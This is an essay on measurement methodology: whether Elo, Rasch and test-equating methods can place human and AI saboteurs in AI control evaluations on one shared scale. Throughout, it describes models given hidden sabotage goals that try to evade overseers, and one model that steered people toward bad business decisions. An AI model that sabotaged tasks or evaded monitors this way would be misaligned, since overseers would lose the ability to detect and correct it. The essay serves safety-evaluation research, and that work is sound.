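# Can one rating scale fairly compare human and AI saboteurs in control evaluations?

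## What is being compared, and what a rating is

A control evaluation is a safety test for artificial intelligence. One participant, the saboteur, gets an ordinary job and a hidden harmful goal, and an overseer tries to notice anything wrong. The overseer may be a person, an AI model or a whole system of checks. The saboteur is usually an AI model, because the purpose is to find out how much damage a model could do if it tried, but a person can take the same role with the same job and hidden goal. We might then want to rate both on one scale, as tournament chess players are rated. Whether that scale would be fair or meaningful is a question about measurement.

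### A job, a hidden goal and an overseer

Most safety tests look for errors or bad tendencies in a model that is not working against the tester. Designers of control evaluations instead assume that the model is deliberately trying to get past the safeguards, as *Control Evaluations*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety center CeSIA, explains. They also give the model its bad intentions. Anthropic's *SHADE-Arena*, a set of such tests released in 2025, measures whether models can carry out sabotage, not whether they would want to.

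A run can end in three ways: the saboteur reaches the hidden goal unnoticed, the overseer catches the saboteur before or after it reaches the goal, or the overseer sees nothing suspicious and no harm occurs, perhaps because the saboteur lacked the ability. Only the first counts as a success for the saboteur. In one of the tests in Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), the model playing saboteur won only if it did real harm and the harm went undetected. SHADE-Arena required slightly more. It paired each of 17 ordinary tasks with a hidden one, and a model had to complete both while keeping the overseer's suspicion below a fixed threshold. Some runs failed because the model had skipped part of its ordinary task.

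So the ability under test, covert capability, is a compound of two abilities: reaching a hidden goal and staying unnoticed. In symbols,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{goal reached}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{goal reached}).$$

Sabotage that is more effective can also raise more suspicion. In another of the 2024 tests, a model tried to steer human participants toward bad business decisions. The most aggressive version led participants to make fewer correct decisions but also made them more suspicious. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on decisions from the subtler versions.

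A single success rate also doesn't show whether a saboteur is better at reaching the goal or at staying unnoticed. In an invented example, one saboteur reaches the goal in 90 percent of runs and stays unnoticed in 30 percent of those, while another reaches it in 30 percent and stays unnoticed in 90 percent of those. Against this overseer, both succeed 27 percent of the time. If a stricter overseer triples each saboteur's odds of detection, the first saboteur's success rate drops to 11.25 percent and the second's to 22.5 percent.

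### Why people play the saboteur

Companies have long paid people to attack their systems to find weak points, a practice known as red teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams for generative AI, participants from technology companies described the work more as interpreting and assessing a system's responses, while some others described red teamers as stand-ins for malicious actors. Control evaluations are a different exercise, but people are plausibly useful in them for a similar reason, since a skilled person is a ready-made example of a capable adversary. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that a model may do worse than it could because its safety training gets in the way or because the request was unclear. A person who understands the adversary's role and has agreed to play it is less likely to fail for those reasons, although people, unlike models, get bored.

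Anthropic has already used people as a baseline for AI overseers, the models that try to detect sabotage. A group of human evaluators read the same SHADE-Arena transcripts as the overseers, and the best models were better at detecting sabotage, even though the people spent more than an hour and a half reading.

A shared rating for human and AI saboteurs would show how a model compares with skilled people, which is far easier to grasp than a bare success rate on unfamiliar tasks. It would also allow someone to date the point at which models overtake those people. The most consequential use would be deciding whether a test with human saboteurs is informative about the risk from a model. Safety researchers already make a related inference about misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the red team may use any resource that a novice misuser would have, so its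 results give a conservative bound on what novices could manage. That inference is from one group of people to another, whereas applying a result from people to a model also requires knowing how much better or worse the model is, in units that predict success.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that in instructions for human red teamers, evaluation is a separate step after the attack, whereas in those for AI agents, scores are used to guide the next attempt. If the same holds for saboteurs, which is an inference, even equal raw success rates for humans and AIs could come from rather different tests.

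### From paired comparisons to ratings

A rating is a number estimated from results so that the difference between two ratings predicts who succeeds and how often. The idea of estimating such numbers from comparisons alone is about a century old.

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens many times does not always prefer the same one, because the impression each makes varies. The verdicts split nearly evenly when the specimens are close in quality and become almost unanimous when they are far apart, so the split can be used to calculate the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, the distance is √2 times *x*, where *x* is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that matches the observed proportion, and the unit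 is the spread of impressions for a single specimen. If a judge prefers one specimen 76 percent of the time, *x* is about 0.71 and the two are one unit apart. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached a similar place from chess in 1928. He wanted to rank players in tournaments where not everyone had met everyone else equally often. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper, knows of no earlier publication of this model for chess strength. Each player has a positive strength *u*, and

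$$P(r \text{ beats } s) = \frac{u_r}{u_r + u_s}.$$

Zermelo then chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Hardly anyone noticed. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952, and the model now bears their names. Its more useful form comes from taking logarithms, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out. With λ as the logarithm of strength,

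$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

In a logistic rating model, the log-odds of one side beating the other equal the difference between their ratings. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve instead, usually gives very similar results on the same data.

The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. This assumption makes ratings useful for comparing participants who never face each other, but it can be false in practice.

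In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch applied the same form to examinations. A person with ability θ meets a question of difficulty *b*, and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

*Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* compares Zermelo's model, in which players compete against each other, with Rasch's, in which people face test items. Rasch's formula is the simplest item response model. A common extension multiplies θ − *b* by a slope, which is larger for questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply.

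The version that most people have heard of is the work of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player. The United States Chess Federation has used his system since 1960 and the World Chess Federation since 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, started from the normal curve, like Thurstone, and chose a unit of 200 points for the typical spread of one player's performances. Most present-day users prefer the logistic form, in which the predicted score of player *a* against player *b* is

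$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with strength written as $10^{R/400}$. If *a* leads by 200 points, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the predicted score for *a* is 76 percent. Thurstone's two specimens were one unit apart at the same percentage.

| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Predicted score |
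|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

After each event, chess federations update a player's rating by adding *K*(*W* − *W*ₑ), where *W* is the player's actual score, *W*ₑ is the expected score, and *K* is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. If *K* is 32, a player with an expected score of 0.76 in a game drops about 24 points after a loss and gains about 8 after a win.

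A saboteur faces a task and its overseer rather than another saboteur, so the natural adaptation looks more like Rasch's examination than a chess match, with the saboteur's rating on one side and the difficulty of the task and overseer on the other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used Elo ratings in a related setting, giving each AI model one score for playing the overseer in a game and another for playing the overseer's opponent.

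Rating the difficulty matters because a success rate depends on both the saboteur and the overseer. In one of Anthropic's 2024 tests, the saboteur succeeded about 10 percent of the time against a weaker overseer model and about 1 percent of the time against a stronger one. Under the Elo formula, the stronger overseer is therefore rated a little over 400 points harder to get past. Without that correction, a person and a model of equal skill could appear to differ tenfold because they had faced different overseers.

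A draw in chess is worth half a point, but a run in which nothing happens has no agreed value. Scoring it as a failure treats it the same as getting caught, while scoring it as half a success lets a saboteur earn points by doing nothing. Ratings can also depend on the overseer, because covert capability is made up of more than one ability. The two imaginary saboteurs who tied at 27 percent would have equal ratings under the milder overseer but differ by about 140 points under the stricter one, so no single rating for each can reproduce both results.

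### What the numbers mean

Adding 500 points to every rating in a list doesn't change any prediction, because the formula depends only on the difference $R_b - R_a$. The overall level of the ratings is therefore arbitrary. Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because chess players were used to it, and he wrote that other numbers would have worked as well.

Suppose one laboratory fits ratings to a pool of human saboteurs, another fits them to a pool of models, and each list has a saboteur rated 1800. We can't tell which of the two is more capable unless something common to both pools links the lists. The missing quantity is the offset, the number of points by which AI saboteurs as a group stand above or below human ones.

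*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sets out the standard classification of scales, and three of its types help clarify what kind of scale a rating is.

An order shows only who is ahead, like finishing places in a race. A scale with equal steps, such as Celsius, also shows by how much, but its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A scale with a true zero, such as mass, also allows ratios. *Theory of Measurement* distinguishes the last two by what we are free to choose, which is only the unit for mass, but both the unit and the zero point for everyday temperature.

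Elo designed his ratings as a scale with equal steps. A lead of 100 points is supposed to predict a score of 64 percent anywhere on the list, among novices or grandmasters, but a player at 2000 is not twice as good as one at 1000. The scale also has no natural bottom. No difference in points, however large, brings the predicted score to zero, so a saboteur who never succeeds has no finite rating, and Elo's formula gives no rating for a score of 0 or 100 percent. This is a practical nuisance with hard tests, because on some SHADE-Arena tasks in 2025, nearly every model failed even over dozens of attempts.

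The shared scale's equal steps let its users predict success rates. Suppose skilled people succeed in 10 percent of runs against some overseer. The formula predicts about 3 percent for a model rated 200 points below them and 26 percent for one rated 200 points above. A ranking could show whether the model is better or worse than the people, but it could not supply either figure. Because the predictions depend on the size of the gap, an offset that is wrong by a few hundred points can turn a comfortable estimate of risk into an alarming one, or the reverse.

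### Three answers

One argument for rating human and AI saboteurs on the same scale is that a rating summarizes results and is calculated the same way whether a person or a model produced them.

A more cautious answer is to keep separate scales for human and AI saboteurs and publish a conversion between them that holds only for stated tasks, overseers and skill levels.

The last is to keep separate measures and report how people and models did without converting one into the other.

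The choice among them turns on four points of fact:

- whether a control evaluation measures the same ability in people and in models, the condition that test designers call measurement invariance;
- whether a few shared opponents or tasks are enough to tie machine ratings to human ones, so that a gap in points predicts results across the divide as well as within each group;
- whether covert skill fits a single order, or whether saboteurs and overseers have particular strengths and weaknesses that no one number can capture;
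- whether a given rating keeps its meaning as people gain experience and new models replace old ones.

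## The case for one scale

If a task and its overseer are equally difficult for everyone, we can compare the results of human and AI saboteurs who never play against each other, as we compare the marks of students who sit the same exam. A single scale is then just a convenient way to record those results.

### Overseers and tasks as common opponents

Let *s* be the rating of the saboteur, *o* the rating of the overseer and *t* the rating of the task. Then

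$$\log \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = s - o - t,$$

or, in Elo points,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(o + t - s)/400}}.$$

Suppose the saboteur is rated 300, the overseer 200 and the task 100. The exponent is zero, so the saboteur succeeds in half of the runs. If the overseer is rated 600 instead, the odds of success fall to 1 to 10, a success rate of 9 percent. The formula has no term for whether the saboteur is a person. The offset is the average *s* of the AI saboteurs minus the average *s* of the human ones.

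The formula assumes that the ratings are additive, so that an overseer who is 100 points stricter is 100 points stricter on every task and toward every saboteur. This would be false of an overseer who reads code well and spreadsheets badly.

Examiners have long had the same problem with essays and spoken tests, where a mark depends on the student, the question and how strict the marker is. Since 1989 they have had the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each of these its own rating. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a guide from the publisher of software for fitting the model, describes each marker as an independent expert with a particular degree of leniency or severity. Replacing the marker with an overseer gives the formula above. Applying the model this way is an inference, since a marker isn't trying to catch anyone, but a strict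 overseer lowers every saboteur's results much as a strict marker lowers every student's.

Fitting the ratings doesn't require special software either. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan treat the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions as special cases of logistic regression, which any statistics package can run.

### Why the overseer should drop out

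A tester has to pick a few overseers and tasks out of many, and a comparison that changed with the choice would be worth little. Rasch's central claim for his model was that the choice doesn't matter. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, showed that one can estimate the abilities of people without knowing the difficulties of the questions, and the difficulties without knowing the abilities. For two saboteurs A and B who face the same overseer on the same task, the simplest version is a subtraction:

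$$(s_A - o - t) - (s_B - o - t) = s_A - s_B.$$

A stricter overseer lowers both saboteurs' log-odds by the same amount, and the gap between them stays where it was.

The same thing happens in single runs. Let A and B each make one attempt, and throw away the cases in which both succeed or both fail. Write $u = 10^{s/400}$ for each saboteur's strength and $d = 10^{(o+t)/400}$ for the combined difficulty. The chance that A succeeds and B fails is

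$$\frac{u_A}{u_A + d} \times \frac{d}{u_B + d},$$

and the chance of the reverse has the same denominators, with $u_B d$ on top in place of $u_A d$. So among the cases that remain,

$$P(\text{A is the one who succeeded}) = \frac{u_A}{u_A + u_B}.$$

This is Zermelo's formula for a game of chess. The result doesn't depend on the overseer's difficulty, so the two saboteurs can be compared as if they had played each other.

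Rasch later named this property specific objectivity. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* reproduces his 1977 wording, in which the comparison of two objects does not depend on the choice of "agent" (here, the overseer and task). This independence holds only within a stated frame of reference. Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, later proved that if one requires this property and the outcomes are independent of one another, the model must be logistic with additive ratings, and its scale has equal steps. So anyone who wants to compare people with AI models in a way that does not depend on the overseers has almost no choice of formula.

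Real results may not obey the formula, but Rasch made sure this could be checked. In one of his studies, children read several texts aloud while someone counted their misreadings. He grouped the children by their total number of mistakes and found that the texts kept the same relative difficulty in every group. The equivalent check for saboteurs would be to group them by kind and see whether overseers keep the same relative difficulty for people as for AI models. If they don't, test designers call it differential item functioning, or DIF.

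### What the offset rests on

Results yield ratings only when they meet a condition that Zermelo found and Ford proved again in 1957. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state it in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, however we divide the participants into two groups, somebody in the first group must have beaten somebody in the second. In a control evaluation, the participants are the saboteurs and each pairing of an overseer with a task. A pairing wins when its overseer stops the saboteur. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition as a picture. If we draw an arrow from every winner to everyone that winner has beaten, there must be a route along the arrows from each participant to every other. A further convention, such as making all the ratings sum to zero, then fixes the zero point.

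The condition fails if human saboteurs face one overseer, AI saboteurs face another, and nobody takes part in both groups. Bong and Rinaldo write that "no amount of data" can then settle the order of two participants from different groups. The software still produces ratings, however. In an example from Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, which has two unconnected groups of students, a student in the first appears to lead one in the second by 0.54 units of log-odds, or about 94 Elo points. The lead is meaningless because adding any constant to every rating in the first group would fit the results equally well.

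If the data have already been collected, Winsteps suggests assuming either that the tasks were equally hard or that the two groups of people were equally able. The second assumption is reasonable if people were assigned to tasks at random. It is useless for comparing human and AI saboteurs, because no one can randomly assign a saboteur to be human or AI, and assuming the groups are equal sets the offset to zero without evidence. The first assumption means guessing that two different overseers are equally strict. It is better to collect the missing results by having some participants do both tasks. An overseer or task that appears in both pools for this purpose is called an anchor.

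The condition can also fail when all the results go one way, which leaves a whole group without a finite rating, just as it does a single saboteur. If AI saboteurs get past the shared overseer in every run but sometimes fail against a stricter one that no person has ever faced, the ratings within the AI group are finite, but the offset between the groups is infinite. To get a usable figure, the tester needs both successes and failures from both groups against the overseers and tasks they have in common. Ten thousand more runs against other overseers can make the ratings within a group more precise, but they can't make the offset finite.

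Good anchors are overseers whom people and AI models both get past fairly often, because a run carries the most information when success and failure are equally likely. The amount is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 0.01 at 1 percent, the rate Anthropic's saboteur managed in 2024 against the stronger of two overseers. At that rate, it takes about 25 runs to learn as much as from one run at 50 percent.

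When most examinees get only one mark, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that all the markers score one common set of examinees. For saboteurs, by inference, the shared runs would test every overseer against the same mixed group of people and AI models.

One scale can compare people and an AI model even if they never faced the same overseer. If people and an early model have faced one overseer, and the early model and a newer one have faced another, the early model links the newer one to people. But errors build up along a chain of such links. Three links with independent uncertainties of 25 points each give a total uncertainty of about 43 points.

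### A worked example

Take the smallest case, one overseer and one task. In invented results, people succeed in 40 of 100 runs and AI models in 60 of 100. The people's odds of success are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the models' are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The second figure is 2.25 times the first, and in Elo points that is

$$400 \times \log_{10} 2.25 \approx 141.$$

So the offset is 141 points in the models' favor. Its standard error, in log-odds, comes from the four counts:

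$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 0.289.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, and by 173.7 to convert log-odds to Elo points, gives a margin of about 98 points on either side, so the offset could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 239 points.

Evaluators could use the offset to predict how models will do against a new overseer that only people have faced. If people get past the new overseer in 10 percent of runs, an offset of 141 points predicts 20 percent for the models. The table shows how that prediction becomes more precise with more runs, assuming the same two success rates hold and the people's 10 percent is exact.

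| Runs per side | 95% interval for the offset | Predicted success rate for models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 to 239 points | 12% to 31% |
| 400 | 92 to 190 points | 16% to 25% |
| 1,550 | 116 to 166 points | 18% to 22% |

An interval of plus or minus 25 points takes about 1,550 runs each from AI models and people. The main constraint on the model runs is computing cost. If a human run takes two hours, which is a guess, the human runs would take 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Even with unlimited model runs, people would still have to supply about 770.

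These figures also treat every human run as independent, as though a different person had done each one. In practice, a laboratory would hire a few people and give each of them many runs. Suppose skilled people differ from one another with a standard deviation of 100 points, and 20 of them take part. However many runs each one does, their average is uncertain by about 44 points as an estimate for skilled people in general. Reducing that uncertainty to 25 points takes at least 62 people, before counting any uncertainty from the runs themselves. The same arithmetic applies to AI models if the aim is to describe them as a group, but a laboratory may care only about the model it is about to deploy.

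Testing the idea of a common scale requires a second overseer that both people and models face. More runs against the first one can't test it, because two success rates always yield some offset. Suppose people get past the second overseer in 10 percent of runs. If the models do so in about 20 percent, the 141-point offset from the first overseer correctly predicted the result. If the models manage only 5 percent, the offset there is about −130, and no single number of points describes the difference between the two groups. In principle, then, a few hundred well-chosen runs could refute the single scale or give it some real support.

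### Scales that already exist

Developers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, have already built scales like this, but most have rated only AI models.

The most widely used is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The method behind it comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores. Their formula is an item response model with a slope,

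$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve as in Rasch's formula, $C_m$ is the capability of the AI model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ says how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Because the slopes are free, one can stretch the whole scale as well as shift it without changing a single predicted score. An Elo scale needs one fixed point, and this one needs two, as Celsius does. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calls the scale arbitrary.

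The index shows that stitching works across many models and benchmarks. Hardly any early model has a useful score on the benchmarks that separate the latest ones, but overlapping results in between connect them. Ho and colleagues kept the overlap strong by leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A scale like this is attractive for rating saboteurs because it has no ceiling. When AI models get past every overseer in the pool, testers can add stricter overseers and keep using the old ratings.

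Neither Epoch AI nor Ho and colleagues rated any people. The scale is linked to human performance only indirectly, through the time people need to complete tasks. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly well (*R*² = 0.85). The time horizon is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Still, the formula has no term specific to machines, so a person who took enough of the benchmarks could be given a score just as a model is.

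A 2026 proposal for measuring AI models beyond human level uses no human examiners. The models write questions for one another, and a model earns more when the others differ widely in how confident they are of the answer to its question. No examiner has to be more capable than the participants. The first trial had 11 models and no people.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AGI-Elo*, came closer to what a scale for saboteurs would need. They gave ratings to both "agents", their term for AI models and people, and individual test cases, such as a photograph or an exam question. Every match is between one agent and one test case, and an agent that handles the test case correctly takes rating points from it. They applied this method to six datasets in image recognition, object detection, question answering, programming and driving, with 7 to 20 agents on each.

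On one of the six, a driving dataset called NAVSIM, one of the seven agents was human. The human's rating was 20.7 points below that of the hardest driving situation, while the best AI model's was 232.5 points below. Published ratings of this kind therefore place a person and a machine on one scale, with the person about 212 points ahead. That makes the person's odds on any given driving situation about 3.4 times as good. But this evidence is limited, because the human entry comes from the dataset's own reference driving, and one entry can't show how much drivers vary.

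Sun and colleagues also compared predicted with actual scores, grouping test cases by rating. The average error ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points across the six datasets, which they take as support for comparing agents through test cases. I would expect roughly the same of AI saboteurs rated through shared overseers.

But 93 of the 94 entries across the six datasets were machines, so this evidence is far more about comparing AI models with one another than with people.

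*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses a shared scale for a narrower purpose, to find questions that skilled people answer correctly but computers get wrong. It places a representative skilled person and a representative computer system in the same item response model, and scores how adversarial each question is by subtracting the computer's probability of a correct answer from the person's.

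Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for a common scale in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They want human performance to define the units because, in their view, a pool of AI models changes too quickly to be a good reference. On their scales, a question's level depends on the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and each further level divides that share by a constant. If the constant is 10, a question that 1 person in 100 can answer is one level above one that 1 in 10 can answer.

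Romero and colleagues used existing results from large numbers of people, collected for other purposes in school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS, reasoning tests and the UK Biobank health study. Since none of these samples represents the whole world, they asked language models to estimate how a wider population would have done. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, lower than the correlation of about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted success rates.

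Romero and colleagues also address the most obvious objection, that difficulty works too differently in people and in AI for a common scale to be realistic. They argue that human and AI errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, AI models' success rate falls along the usual logistic curve as difficulty rises. The same holds for longer software tasks when difficulty is measured by how long people take. If this pattern extends to overseers and hidden goals, which none of these tests can check, then whatever is hard for a human saboteur will tend to be hard for an AI one. Such a correlation supports a common order of difficulty, but a fixed offset also requires the gap in log-odds to stay the same from one overseer to the next.

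## The case for a limited link, from educational testing

If the gap between people and AI models grows steadily as overseers get stricter, a fixed offset can't describe it, but a conversion between two separate scales still might. Educational testers have worked on such conversions since the First World War, because schools, colleges and armies use different tests and want to compare the scores. They usually advise deciding first what the converted score is for. A laboratory that converted AI ratings into human ones would likewise have to state its purpose for doing so.

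### From prediction to equating

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, ranks the ways of linking two tests by how much users may do with the result. The least demanding is prediction, which turns a score on one test into the best guess at a score on another. The tests don't have to measure the same thing. If they have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, someone 100 points above average on test X should score about 80 above average on test Y. But someone 80 points above average on Y should score only about 64 above average on X, so a table for predicting Y from X can't be used to predict X from Y.

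A concordance instead matches the two score distributions, pairing each score on X with the score on Y that has the same percentile in a stated group. The conversion works in both directions, but only for that group. The best-known example connects the SAT and the ACT, two US college admissions tests. The right conversion between them differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of one combined SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score matched to it. Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen (2009), in *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts*, note that testers make concordance tables more because users ask for them than because the tables predict accurately.

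Equating is the strongest kind of link. It applies to alternate forms of one test, built to the same specification, and corrects for accidental differences in difficulty. Users can then use scores from the forms interchangeably for any purpose.

The link between ratings of human and AI saboteurs could also be weaker than all of these. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) uses "moderation" for links between tests with different specifications and different kinds of test takers, which support only very general comparisons. If the people and models shared no overseers, their ratings could be linked only in this way, and matching the two distributions would assume an offset of zero.

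### The requirements for equating

Moses lists six requirements. Five appear in Dorans and Holland's *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000): the same construct, equal reliability, symmetry, equity and population invariance. The other is equal conditions of measurement, which Michael Kolen, who wrote a textbook on equating with Robert Brennan, described in 2007. Moses calls the requirements aspirational because real tests rarely meet them perfectly. All these writers had examinations in mind, so applying the requirements to saboteurs is an inference.

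Covert capability combines two abilities, staying unnoticed and reaching the goal, but that alone doesn't rule out equating human and AI ratings. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) requires only that the two scores measure the same dimension, even if it is a complex one. But the two abilities must have the same weight in both scores. If people's ratings mostly reflect whether they stay unnoticed, while models' ratings mostly reflect whether they reach the goal, the two scales measure different dimensions.

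For conditions to be equal, the instructions, layout, timing, scoring and aids must match, and so must things that are harder to control, such as why someone is taking the test. A laboratory can give people and models the same instructions and tools. An equal time limit is much harder to define when a person works for two hours and a model finishes in minutes. A human-AI comparison will probably never have fully equal conditions.

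A test's reliability is how little a score would change if the same participant took the test again. The National Research Council's chapter includes an old piece of testers' lore that an examinee who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable form, because it gives a better chance of a lucky score. Human saboteurs with a dozen runs each would have much noisier ratings than models with thousands, and the person at the top of the list would be there partly by luck. More human runs would fix this but would cost more money.

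Symmetry means that converting a rating and then converting it back returns the original number. Concordances meet this requirement and predictions don't.

The equity requirement comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who wrote in 1980 that test takers at every level of ability should have no reason to prefer either test. Lord also proved that only perfectly reliable scores can satisfy this requirement, so in practice tests meet it only to a degree. A saboteur can't choose between taking the test as a person and taking it as a model, so here equity should mean that a person and a model with the same converted rating succeed equally often against the same overseers. Otherwise, someone deciding on safeguards would still need to know whether a rating came from a person or a model.

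Population invariance requires the conversion to be the same whichever group testers use to calculate it. Linn and colleagues call this the most accessible check on whether two tests measure the same thing. Dorans and Holland proposed measuring departures from invariance as the root-mean-square difference between the conversions for separate groups and the conversion for all groups combined. Suppose a pool of saboteurs is half novices and half experts. If a rating of 300 converts to 400 for the novices, 500 for the experts and 450 for the whole pool, the difference at that rating is 50.

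AI models may not even form a single population. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, compared five families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. They rescored the models on the half of the questions whose difficulty varied least between families, keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, 17 to 29 percentage points more than with randomly chosen questions. A human-AI conversion calculated from one developer's models might therefore be somewhat wrong for another's, enough to matter when the comparison is close.

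A human-AI scale clearly doesn't meet the requirements for equating, but it could work as something like a concordance if the same conversion held for different groups of people and different groups of models.

### Who takes which test

In the simplest linking design, one group takes both tests. Half of its members can take them in reverse order, so that fatigue and learning affect both tests alike. The testers then match the two score distributions and check how closely the scores correlate. People could do this with two sets of overseers, and so could models, which can start each run with no memory of the last one. The design can't connect people with models directly, because no participant belongs to both groups. But a laboratory could directly test population invariance between people and models by using the design once with each and checking whether the conversion between the two sets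 of overseers comes out the same.

If taking two tests is too much for each person, testers randomly split one group in half and give each half a different test. Random assignment makes the halves roughly equal in ability, so any sizable difference in scores must come from the tests. This method needs more participants than giving everyone both tests to reach the same precision.

Testers also compare paper and computer exams by randomly assigning students to one or the other, so the gap in scores shows the effect of the format. A laboratory can likewise randomly decide which overseer a person faces, but not whether a participant is a human or an AI. A gap between human and AI results therefore combines differences in the saboteurs' capability with differences in how the test treats each kind of participant. Comparing a model's score with the score it would have received as a person would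 separate the two, but no experiment can measure that second score.

A human-AI comparison can use only the remaining design, in which one group takes test X, a different group takes test Y, and both take a set of common items. Testers use the common items to estimate the difference in ability between the groups, then attribute any remaining difference in scores to the tests. For saboteurs, the common items would be shared tasks and overseers, which a single scale also relies on as anchors.

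This requires assumptions about how the people would have done on Y and the models on X, which nobody has measured. The anchor should also be a small version of both tests. Suppose the full tests mix programming and office tasks, but the shared tasks are all programming. If models are relatively better at programming, the link will exaggerate their lead on the office tasks. The National Research Council's chapter points out that this bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

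### Correcting the offset and the stretch

Suppose people and models have both faced the same three overseers, and a laboratory has fitted one set of ratings to the people's runs and another to the models'. Each overseer now has a rating on both scales. A linear link uses these pairs to convert a rating *a* on the AI scale into a rating *h* on the human scale:

$$h = \mu_H + \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_A}(a - \mu_A),$$

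where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three overseers' ratings on each scale. The means correct the offset, and the ratio of standard deviations corrects the stretch.

In an invented example, the overseers' ratings are 100, 300 and 500 on the human scale and 0, 100 and 200 on the AI scale. The means are 300 and 100, and the standard deviations are about 163 and 82. So

$$h = 300 + 2(a - 100).$$

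Each point on the AI scale is worth two on the human scale, and a model rated 150 converts to 400. Adding only the 200-point difference between the means would give 350. The error grows with distance from the mean, so a model rated 300 would convert to 500 instead of 700.

| Overseer | Human scale | AI scale | Person rated 400 succeeds | Model rated 150 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 0 | 85% | 70% |
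| Medium | 300 | 100 | 64% | 57% |
| Strict | 500 | 200 | 36% | 43% |

The person and the model have the same converted rating, but they succeed at different rates against all three overseers. Their success rates would match only against an overseer rated 400 on the human scale, which would stop each of them half the time. This link therefore fails the equity requirement. Equal ratings here mean only that the two saboteurs have the same break-even point.

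The link can still predict success rates if the laboratory converts the overseer's rating instead of the saboteur's. Suppose only people have faced a fourth overseer, rated 450 on the human scale. That rating converts to 175 on the AI scale, so the model rated 150 should succeed 46 percent of the time. If the laboratory corrected only the offset, it would predict 36 percent. Neither method would be trustworthy for an overseer rated 900, far outside the range of the shared overseers.

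Real overseers would not fall on a perfectly straight line, and sparse data can make one scale look stretched when it isn't, because random error spreads ratings out. Suppose the overseers are truly 100 points apart on both scales and the AI ratings are exact, but each overseer's human rating comes from about a dozen runs and has a standard error of about 100 points. The calculated stretch would then average about 1.3 instead of 1.

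### The 1999 refusal

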